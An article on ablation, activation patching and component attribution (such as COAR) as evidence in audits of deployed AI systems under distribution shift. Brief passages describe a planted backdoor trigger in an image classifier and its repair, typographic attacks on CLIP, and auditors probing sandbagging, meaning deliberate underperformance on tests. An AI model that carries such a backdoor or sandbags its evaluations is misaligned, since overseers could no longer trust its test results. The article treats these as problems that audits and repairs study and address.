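# Causal attribution to model components as evidence in audits of deployed AI systems under distribution shift

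## Components, ablation and distribution shift

Causal attribution to model components is a family of methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on an input, runs it again on the same input with one part overridden, and compares the two outputs. If the behaviour weakens or disappears, that part probably contributed to it. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Auditors examine AI systems for a regulator, a customer or the developer itself. They are interested in these methods because behavioural testing, which judges a model by its inputs and outputs alone, covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. If auditors knew the mechanism, they might be able to predict behaviour on other inputs. Whether they can depends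 on distribution shift, the difference between the inputs a system receives in use and the test distribution, which is the population from which the auditor drew the test cases.

Much of the early work used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, used models with up to 8 billion. Frontier systems are far larger, and a finding about the size or neatness of a mechanism in GPT-2 small cannot be assumed to hold for them without a new experiment.

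### Networks as graphs

Researchers can draw a neural network as a graph in which nodes compute and edges carry results from one node to another. A component is whatever part of this graph they pick as the unit of analysis.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through the layers along the residual stream, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes as a shared communication channel. Each component reads from the stream, computes something and adds its output back in. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector at the end of a sentence can include information about a name at the beginning. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers consist of artificial neurons and work on each position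 separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Because every component adds to the same stream, the output of a head in layer 2 can reach a head in layer 9 directly, and the connections far outnumber the components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counted about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small.

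Many image classifiers use convolution filters, small grids of weights that slide across a picture and respond to a local pattern such as a curve. Filters and other such components are built from weight matrices, the tables of learned numbers by which a layer multiplies its input. Each row of a matrix produces one number of the layer's output. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) treated the 2,306 filters of one image classifier as its components, and the 82,944 matrix rows of another as its components.

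A network's structure does not determine how it should be divided into components. Li and Subramani divided the same five language models, of 2 to 4 billion parameters, in two ways. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 components when they counted attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they counted single neurons.

### Ablation and patching

To ablate a component is to override its output or its parameters in order to see how the model's output changes. Shah and colleagues write f(z, C′) for the model's output on example z after ablating the set of components C′, so the effect of the ablation is f(z, C′) minus f(z, ∅), the output with nothing ablated. They add a warning that ablation is not removal. The rest of the network still receives something from the ablated component, and the researcher has to decide what. Three replacements are common:

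- Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input.

The choice among them can change the finding, sometimes by a lot.

Component attribution gives each model component a score that estimates how much it contributes to an output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses it alongside feature attribution, which scores the parts of the input, and data attribution, which scores the training examples. Some methods ablate each component to measure its effect; others save computing time by estimating the effects from gradients or by regression.

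Activation patching is resample ablation with a matched pair of inputs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, explains it with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations, the numbers its components compute. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the stored one from the first run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, and if the output doesn't change, the information was elsewhere.

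The result of such an experiment depends heavily on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate the part of the model that registers the prompt's language, while patching from a sentence about the Louvre would locate the part that deals with the landmark. A claim that some head "is responsible for" an answer is therefore incomplete without a description of what the researcher varied and what stayed fixed.

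Overriding a component also changes what every later component receives. For a narrower test, a researcher can patch a single connection, so that only one later component receives the substitute. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that this method disturbs fewer causal pathways and is usually harder to implement.

### Circuits and the tasks used to find them

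A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. To find one, they need a behaviour defined clearly enough to score automatically, and they have repeatedly used the same few toy tasks.

The best known is indirect object identification, or IOI. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The count of 26 somewhat understates what the task requires, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running throughout. When they knocked out every MLP after the first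 layer, the model could no longer do the task.

Two other tasks recur in the literature. In Greater-Than, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should supply a two-digit number greater than 32. In Docstring, it reads a Python function with partly written documentation and should supply the name of the next argument.

### Necessity and sufficiency

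A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. Neither property implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two earlier ones, A and B. Suppose C works only when A and B are both intact. Ablating either one then breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary, and neither is enough without the other. If C instead works when at least one of them is intact, either is enough, and ablating just one changes nothing. An auditor who ablated components one at a time would then conclude that neither A nor B mattered.

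Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested their Greater-Than circuit for both sufficiency and necessity. Their score was the probability the model gave to valid end years minus the probability it gave to invalid ones, and the intact model scored 81.7%. To test sufficiency, they fed the original sentences to the circuit and sentences whose start year ended in 01 to the rest of the model. The score fell to 72.7%. To test necessity, they swapped the two inputs, and the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

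Ablating any sizeable set of components does some damage, so a necessity test needs a control. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of component types. On most of their six tasks, ablating circuits made of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than ablating the random set. But ablating the circuits of other tasks did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Averaged over models and tasks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other circuits did under one attribution method, and by 5.4 points more under another. The circuits largely shared the same MLP blocks. A component can therefore be necessary for a behaviour simply because nearly everything the model does depends on it, which is of little use to an auditor who wants to know how that one behaviour arises.

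Dividing the models more finely, into single neurons, produced circuits that were specific to their task but varied from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with roughly 80 to 90% for heads and MLP blocks.

### Measuring the effect

A language model ends its computation with a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For IOI,

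logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda favour this measure because it cancels out the effects of components that make names more likely without favouring either one. However, it ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so both names could become improbable while the difference stayed the same.

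The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares whole outputs. If P(y) is the probability that the full model gives to token y, and Q(y) the probability that the ablated model gives to it, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. With only two possible tokens, to which the full model gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the ablated model 0.6 and 0.4, it comes to about 0.23 (using natural logarithms). Any departure counts, including one that improves the answer, and so do many departures that nobody cares about.

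Faithfulness puts a circuit's score on a scale between a fully ablated model and an intact one. In the form that Mueller and colleagues use,

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated),

where "circuit" stands for the score with everything outside the circuit ablated. Take a full model with a logit difference of 4.0, which drops to 0.5 when every component is ablated, and a circuit that reaches 3.3 alone. Its faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

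The baseline can change the score considerably. If the fully ablated model had still scored 2.0, the same circuit's normalized score would have been only 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline when they reported that their IOI circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, so that figure is not directly comparable with later baseline-subtracted figures. The normalized score can also exceed 1. Some heads make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can outscore the full model, even though the omission makes it a worse copy of that model.

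Every one of these figures is an average over some set of inputs, and a different set can give a different figure.

### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

In this literature, "out of distribution" can describe unfamiliar inputs, abnormal activations inside the network, or unfamiliar sets of ablated components. An auditor of a deployed system is asking about unfamiliar inputs, but the other two also matter because either can invalidate the original finding before it is applied to new inputs.

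The most common form of distribution shift is unfamiliar inputs. A circuit found on one set of discovery data transfers if it stays faithful on other inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results don't establish how a model behaves outside the prompts tested. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small illustrates the problem. It works by detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Mary had a good day" to the prompt, which made both names occur twice. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When they added an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the errors. Knowledge of the circuit had suggested where the model would fail, which counts in favour of the method. However, some heads also behaved in a way that the original analysis had not covered, and Wang and colleagues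 acknowledged that they did not fully understand the failure.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how much faithfulness a circuit loses when the questions change. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model lists of objects in boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

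Ablation can cause abnormal activations even on ordinary inputs, because it can put the network into a state that no input would produce. Mueller and colleagues report that resampling is commonly defended on the grounds that it only sets a component to values it would actually take. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a geometric example to show the limit of that defence. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its rim. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r). Each coordinate is realistic on its own, but the combined point is about 1.41r from the origin, outside the disc.

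Moving an activation away from its normal values may do no harm, for instance when the change is in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. It may also switch on a pathway that is dormant in normal use, and the output can then match the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built artificial examples of this. Researchers disagree about how often it happens in real models. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) has since provided cases with known answers, which can be used to score methods for detecting harmful changes.

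Unfamiliar ablation sets are a problem for attribution scores learned from trial ablations. For one of their image classifiers, Shah and colleagues ablated a random 10% of the filters at a time and fitted the scores to the recorded outputs. They call a prediction out of distribution when it concerns a different fraction of the filters, even if the image was already used in the fitting. A hand-picked set of any size raises a similar doubt, because the filters that an auditor would most like to ablate together are unlikely to resemble a random draw.

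## What an audit claims, and the argument from an ablation to deployed behaviour

An audit is a structured check on whether a statement about an organisation or its products is true, or whether the organisation or its products meet some standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which outsiders would audit the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, with access to information that the companies don't publish. An auditor starts from a claim and asks what evidence would support it. The researchers who traced circuits mostly started from a behaviour and asked how the network produced it, so their results don't always match a claim that an auditor needs to settle.

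### A bank that sorts letters

Suppose a bank uses a small transformer to sort customers' letters into queues such as fraud, complaints and financial hardship. The model has 144 attention heads, the same number as GPT-2 small. The bank doesn't want customers' names to affect the sorting, because names often hint at ethnicity or religion.

The developer says that the model uses customers' names only through eight heads. As evidence, the developer wrote 1,000 English letters from a few templates, swapped the name in each, and measured the absolute change in the probability that the model sends the letter to the hardship queue. The average change was 6 percentage points in the intact model and 0.3 points with the eight heads ablated. The bank's customers also write in Polish, Urdu and Spanish, and hardly any of them follow a template.

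Financial auditors ask whether evidence is relevant (it bears on the conclusion they want to draw) and sufficient (there is enough of it). Ten thousand more templated English letters would add a lot of evidence, but almost none of it would be relevant to Polish letters. A random sample of 100 real Polish letters would be relevant but might not be sufficient. Even if none of them changed queue when the auditor swapped the name, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), which may be too high for a bank that handles thousands of letters a month. A single letter that changed queue because of the name while the eight heads were ablated would cast doubt on the word "all".

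### Assurance levels and access to the model

Auditors also have to decide how far to trust evidence that the developer produced. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Auditors at the lowest level take much of what the company tells them at face value, while those at the highest try to rule out deliberate deception. Each level adds to the access that auditors have at the level below.

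| Level | Typical duration | Access to the model | Can the auditor run ablations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box: queries to several versions, with logits | No |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box: partial access, including some use of internals | Only if the agreed access lets the auditor change activations or weights |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box: full access to all models | Yes |
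| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident records and inspection of deployment configurations | Yes |

An AAL-1 auditor could compute a logit difference, since the logits are available, but could not override a head to see how the difference changed. Whether an AAL-2 auditor could do so is less clear. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors at this level use model internals to investigate sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, but an auditor might be able to read activations without being allowed to alter them. They list comprehensive interpretability research only at AAL-3 and above. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 not yet feasible, and thought it might be ready by early 2027 if large investments began soon.

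Much of that difficulty comes from the size and secrecy of frontier companies. The bank could hand over the weights of its letter sorter, and an auditor could run the ablations on an ordinary computer. An auditor with less access might still receive the developer's ablation report, but at AAL-1 could not reproduce it.

### Outside audits in December 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on AI. Each company promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The pledges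 are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The accord's audit clause doesn't require evidence from inside the models, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a single testing methodology. A company could probably meet the commitment with an auditor who looked only at procedures, logs and outputs.

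In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals. According to OpenAI's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the main aims are monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment, and the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish findings, but helping a developer improve a model is a different job from verifying a claim about it for outsiders. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI says there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations.

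The European Union has gone further on access. *Article 92* of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, either to check compliance when its existing information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, an online copy of the law. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may request a model's weights and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". That wording seems broad enough to cover ablation, though the access must suit the objectives of the evaluation. The Commission doesn't have to run ablations, and providers don't have to supply ablation results as a matter of course.

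Neither arrangement covers a narrow model that a bank trains for its own letters. If the bank's auditor wants internal evidence, they will have to decide what claim it should support.

### Production, exclusivity and removal

An ablation might support any of three claims about the eight heads. The production claim is that these heads produce the name effect, which is the shift in the model's output when the name changes. The exclusivity claim is that no other part of the model contributes to the effect. The removal claim is that ablating the heads has removed the effect.

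To test whether the eight heads produce the name effect, the auditor can ablate everything else and check whether swapping names still moves the output by about 6 points. If it does, the eight heads are enough on those letters. Another group of heads might also be enough, so the result doesn't show that only these eight can produce the effect. To test whether removing the eight heads removes the effect, the auditor ablates them and checks whether swapping names still moves the output at all.

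Taken literally, the developer's claim of exclusivity is almost certainly false, because attention heads work on the output of earlier parts of the network. The IOI heads, for example, depended on the MLP layers. A more reasonable version to test is that a customer's name affects the output only through the eight heads.

That version can be false even when removal succeeds. Suppose a ninth head copies information about the name straight to the output, but only after one of the eight has marked where the name is. Ablating the eight also stops this copying, so the name effect disappears, even though some of it went through the ninth head in the intact model. Conversely, the eight heads might be the only active route in the intact model, but another head might take over once they are gone. Removal would then fail even though exclusivity is true of the model in normal use.

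Exclusivity is the hardest of the three to establish because it rules something out for every other part of the model, on every letter within the claim's scope. Ablating the other 136 heads one at a time would miss any that can compensate for each other. Even without the MLP layers, there are 9,180 pairs of heads, 410,040 groups of three, and about 9 × 10^40 possible groups of any size.

As a shortcut, the auditor can hold the eight heads at the values they had with the original name, let the rest of the model process the new name, and check whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the other routes had no net effect on the output for that letter. But two routes with opposite effects can cancel out, and a letter that activates only one of them would then show an effect. So even if the output stays the same for 1,000 letters, it could change for others.

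The developer's test left an average shift of 0.3 points. Someone also has to decide, preferably before seeing the result, whether a shift of that size is small enough to count as "nothing".

### The five premises

The developer's evidence is an observation about 1,000 templated letters. The conclusion the bank wants is that, in everyday use, names affect sorting only through the eight heads. Getting from one to the other takes five premises:

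1. The model that the auditor examined is the model in use.
2. The effect of the ablation shows what the ablated components do in the intact model.
3. The evidence singles out this subset of components.
4. The subset accounts for the model's behaviour on individual inputs, and not only on average.
5. What holds on the test inputs also holds on the inputs met in deployment.

If one of these premises fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the ablation is no longer good grounds for it. An auditor who is 90% confident in each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, would be only about 59% confident (0.9^5) that all five hold. Real doubts probably aren't independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

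The first premise can fail even if the eight heads stay the same. Brundage and colleagues use the term configuration drift for changes in the surrounding system, such as new filters, prompts or routing rules, that make an audit out of date. Suppose the bank starts to translate foreign letters into English before sorting them. The translation program might infer a customer's gender from the name and use it to choose pronouns. The sorter would then receive information from the name through words like "she", and the finding about the eight heads might no longer describe how names influence the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AAL-2 auditors check that the audited model is the deployed one, and that each certificate list the conditions on which it depends.

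An ablation may not show what the heads normally do, because the ablated network differs in some respects from the original. A crude ablation could damage the letter sorter so badly that it sent every letter to the general enquiries queue. The name effect would then be zero, but only because the model could no longer sort letters. Ablations can also mislead in less obvious ways, when the replacement values are unrealistic or when other heads compensate for the loss.

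The third premise concerns rival explanations. There are about 3.8 trillion ways to choose eight heads out of 144, and the developer has tested very few of them. If ablating a different eight reduced the name effect just as much, the auditor would have no reason to prefer the set in the report. Li and Subramani found overlapping circuits, which suggests that this is a practical worry.

An average can also hide large shifts in a few letters. A mean shift of 0.3 points over 1,000 letters could come from every letter shifting by 0.3 points, which would rarely change a queue, or from ten letters shifting by 30 points each while the other 990 didn't move. The customers who wrote those ten letters would have good grounds for complaint.

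Even if the developer's claim were correct for all the templated letters, the fifth premise would still need support. Polish changes the ending of a surname according to its grammatical role, so "Kowalski" can appear as "Kowalskiego". Many Spanish customers have two surnames. A tokenizer trained mostly on English may split such names into more pieces, and a real letter may mention the name only in the signature, while the template put it in the first line. Any of these differences might cause the model to use other heads. Or the same eight heads may handle names in all four languages, and the auditor can't determine which is the case from the English test. The box-tracking experiment by Rai and colleagues gives some reason for caution, since their circuit transferred poorly from one list position to another even though the language stayed the same.

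The bank could shorten the argument by deploying the ablated model. The question would then be whether that model still responds to names, which the auditor could test directly by swapping names in its input. The auditor would not need to infer what the eight heads did in the original model, or show that no other eight heads would have served as well. The auditor would still have to confirm that the bank was running the modified model, look at individual letters as well as the average, and justify the step from test letters to real ones.

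## Predicting the effect of ablation, and using it to repair a model

The bank's letter sorter has too many possible groups of heads for an auditor to ablate each one. In 2024, Shah and colleagues addressed this problem with COAR (component attribution via regression), which runs a model under a large random sample of ablations and uses the results to fit a simple formula that estimates the effects of the remaining ablations. COAR is the clearest formal statement of component attribution so far, and they also used it to repair faulty models.

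### Scores that add up

COAR predicts f(z, C′), the output on example z with the components C′ ablated. Shah and colleagues call this quantity a component counterfactual, because it describes what the model would do under an intervention. For image classifiers, they measure the output by the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The margin is positive when the model classifies the image correctly.

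A linear component attribution approximates this function by a sum. Each component i gets a score wᵢ for example z, and

f(z, C′) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ,

where b is a constant and the sum runs over the components left intact. If a component has a score of 2, the formula adds 2 to the margin whenever that component is intact, regardless of what else is missing. Real networks aren't this simple. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is the wrong shape for a network whose parts interact, and Zhang and colleagues likewise note that summing the scores abstracts away the relationships between components. Whether the approximation is good enough has to be settled by experiment.

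COAR finds the scores for one example in two steps:

1. Choose a random subset containing a fixed share of the components, set their parameters to zero, run the model on the example and record the margin. Repeat this many thousands of times with new subsets.
2. Use linear regression to find the scores and the constant that minimise the squared difference between the recorded margins and those the formula gives.

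An alternative that takes less compute is to ablate one component at a time and score it by the resulting change. But this measures each component's effect only when all the others are intact.

### An example with three filters

Suppose a classifier has three filters, A, B and C, and the intact model has a margin of 5 on a photograph of a cat. A researcher tries six ablations. (COAR always ablates the same share of the components, but mixing single filters with pairs makes this small example solvable by hand.)

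| Filters ablated | Measured margin | Margin from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| A and B | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| A and C | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| B and C | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The best-fitting scores are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, with b = −2. When A and C are missing, only B's score remains, so the formula gives −2 + 2 = 0.

Ablating one filter at a time gives a different answer. The margin falls from 5 to 1 without A and from 5 to 4.5 without C, so their scores would be 4 and 0.5. With both removed, the measured margin is −0.5 and the model no longer recognises the cat, but subtracting both scores from 5 predicts a margin of 0.5, at which it still would. The prediction is wrong because C matters more once A is missing, when removing C lowers the margin by 1.5 instead of 0.5. The regression partly captures this, because its data include trials without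 A, but no single score for C can be right both with and without A.

### How accurate the predictions are

Shah and colleagues tested COAR mainly on three image classifiers, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Model and data | Components | Share ablated per trial | Trials per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
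| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 matrix rows | 5% | 200,000 |

For each image, they then ablated new random subsets and computed the correlation between the measured and predicted margins. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters ablated, COAR's average correlation was 0.65. The best of the four alternatives, one-at-a-time ablation, averaged 0.34. Squaring these figures suggests that COAR explains roughly 42% of the variation and one-at-a-time ablation roughly 12%. That is a large improvement, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

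Prediction accuracy fell slowly as the ablations grew. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.74 when 10% of the filters were ablated (the same fraction as in the fitting), 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. The correlation would be perfect even if every predicted change were half its true size, so an auditor who cares about the size of a change also needs to check the prediction errors.

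COAR also worked on two language models, both small by current standards. For GPT-2 on short children's stories, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.89, depending on the share of components ablated. For Microsoft's Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions about a passage, it was between 0.58 and 0.66. Shah and colleagues grouped Phi-2's matrix rows into blocks of ten to keep the number of components manageable.

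At 100,000 trials per image, computing attributions for 1,000 images takes 100 million evaluations of the model. An auditor could use fewer trials, since cutting the number to a fifth lowered the CIFAR-10 correlation only from about 0.7 to 0.65. Even so, nobody has shown that the method is practical for a frontier model.

### Each attribution belongs to one input

COAR fits a new set of scores for every input. To get the scores for a Polish letter, the bank's auditor would have to run the sorter on that letter thousands of times. A single ordinary run would show which queue the intact sorter puts it in. The scores add an estimate of how the sorter would sort that letter with various heads missing, but they don't predict what the intact sorter will do with a letter that nobody has tried.

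A figure in an appendix to the COAR paper, on whether attributions "generalize to out-of-distribution examples", could easily be misread as showing that the scores for a clean image also hold for its corrupted version. It reports correlations between 0.6 and 0.8 on six corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, but Shah and colleagues computed those attributions from trials on the corrupted images themselves. Their result is still useful, because it shows that a sum of scores remains a fair approximation on corrupted images. To test whether the scores carry over from clean images, they would have had to fit them on the clean image and use them to predict ablations on the corrupted one.

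An auditor could still look for a pattern across many inputs. If the same eight heads scored highest on many kinds of English, Polish and Urdu letters, it would be reasonable to expect them to matter for Spanish letters too. The variety of the letters would justify that expectation, and a more accurate regression on each letter would do little to strengthen it.

### Repairing a model by ablation

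Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose components to ablate permanently, a procedure they call COAR-Edit. It needs a few target examples, on which the model's behaviour should change, and a few reference examples, on which it should stay the same. For each component, the researcher compares the average score on the two sets:

τ = (mean target score − mean reference score) / standard error of the difference.

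A strongly negative τ marks a component that hurts performance on the target examples much more than on the reference examples. The researcher ablates the components with the most negative values to raise accuracy on the targets, or those with the most positive values to lower it. The researcher must also choose how many to ablate, for instance by checking accuracy on a separate validation set.

| Behaviour to change | Components ablated | Accuracy on the affected images | Side effects |
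|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising chain-link fences | 8 of 22,720 filters | 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Errors on waterbirds photographed over land | 210 of 22,720 filters | 64% to 83% | No loss of average accuracy |
| Errors on blond men in celebrity photographs | 26 of 22,720 filters | 47% to 85% | Overall test accuracy fell by 5% |
| Response to a planted trigger | 25 filters, about 1% | 37% to 84% | Change of at most 1% on clean images |
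| Confusion by synthetic text in the picture | 300 of 82,944 matrix rows | 51% to 89% | No loss on images without text |

Several of these repairs are relevant to distribution shift. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training pictures of waterbirds have water behind them, so the classifier learns to rely on the background. It then does badly on waterbirds pictured over land, and its overall accuracy would fall if such pictures became common in use. Ablating 210 filters removed much of this weakness. The researchers chose those filters using only ten examples from the failing group and ten others.

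The fence experiment includes a direct test on unfamiliar inputs. Shah and colleagues chose the eight filters using ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested the edited model on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, and on altered images such as scenes at dusk. Accuracy on fences fell there too, while average accuracy held up, so the choice of filters carried over to new inputs. However, this result supports a claim about removing the filters and about the edited model, because the researchers measured that model's accuracy on the new images.

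The trigger repair is a narrower success. The researchers had planted a small blue square in half of the training images of airplanes, and the model learned to associate the square with airplanes. Adding the square to test images cut the model's accuracy from 89% to 37%. The repair raised the correlation between its outputs on paired images with and without the square from 0.41 to 0.92. But the test images contained the same square as the examples used to find the filters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair would also work on a trigger of a different shape, or on a second trigger that nobody knew about.

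Each of these repairs started from a failure that the researchers already had examples of. An auditor can use COAR-Edit to fix such a failure, or to check a fix, but not to discover unnoticed failures. A developer who reports a successful repair on a single input has also shown little about the mechanism, because a few well-chosen ablations may be able to make almost any individual output right or wrong. Shah and colleagues found that they could correct any misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set by ablating a few filters, usually with almost no loss of overall accuracy. In one case, ablating three filters changed the prediction from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". They could also make the model misclassify images that it had got right.

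### From synthetic to real text attacks

The best-tested repair concerns CLIP, a family of models that match images with text descriptions. CLIP classifiers are vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which text in an image changes the model's answer. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of a cat "goose" if the word "Goose" is written across it. Shah and colleagues chose the 300 matrix rows using text digitally added to pictures, and the repair also worked on photographs with real written labels, where accuracy rose from 54% to 86%. Their dataset had only 180 images of household objects.

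In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of transfer on five versions of CLIP of different sizes. They ranked attention heads by how much each attended to the text in an image, and ablated them in that order. They kept an ablation only if it improved accuracy under synthetic attack, and stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by a percentage point. The heads they ablated made up at most 10.1% of the total. On three datasets of real attacks, every model's accuracy rose by between 9 and 31 points.

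That is good evidence that a repair can survive a change from artificial to real inputs, at least when the two share an obvious feature such as written words. But Hufe and colleagues blocked the heads from writing to the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image, and many systems that combine images with language also read the vectors for individual patches, which can still carry the text. The researchers also didn't test the defence against attackers who adapt to it. They repaired a model that diagnoses skin lesions too, but they selected the heads again using skin images, so this success isn't evidence that one set of heads works everywhere.

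Liu, Ye and colleagues improved on these results without labelled images in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026). Across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, accuracy under attack improved by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1%. In one variant, they suppress a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. This reduces the side effects but adds another dependence on the test distribution, because the suppression may switch on too often or too rarely if the images in use differ from those used to set the threshold.

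### Where a fact is and where to change it

The success of COAR-Edit seems to conflict with an earlier result about language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examines causal tracing, a method for finding where a model holds a fact. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that it no longer answers "Seattle", then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carried information about the fact. Developers of model-editing methods had used such results to choose which layer's weights to rewrite.

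Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing is a good guide to where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, traced each one, and then tried to replace it with a falsehood by editing one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If tracing were a good guide, edits should have worked best at the layers where the fact showed up most strongly. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing strength and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

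They also measured how much of the variance in editing success each factor explained. With ROME, an editing method designed around causal tracing, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. With other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%. Even for the goal most like tracing, making the model give the right answer despite the noise, it was better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

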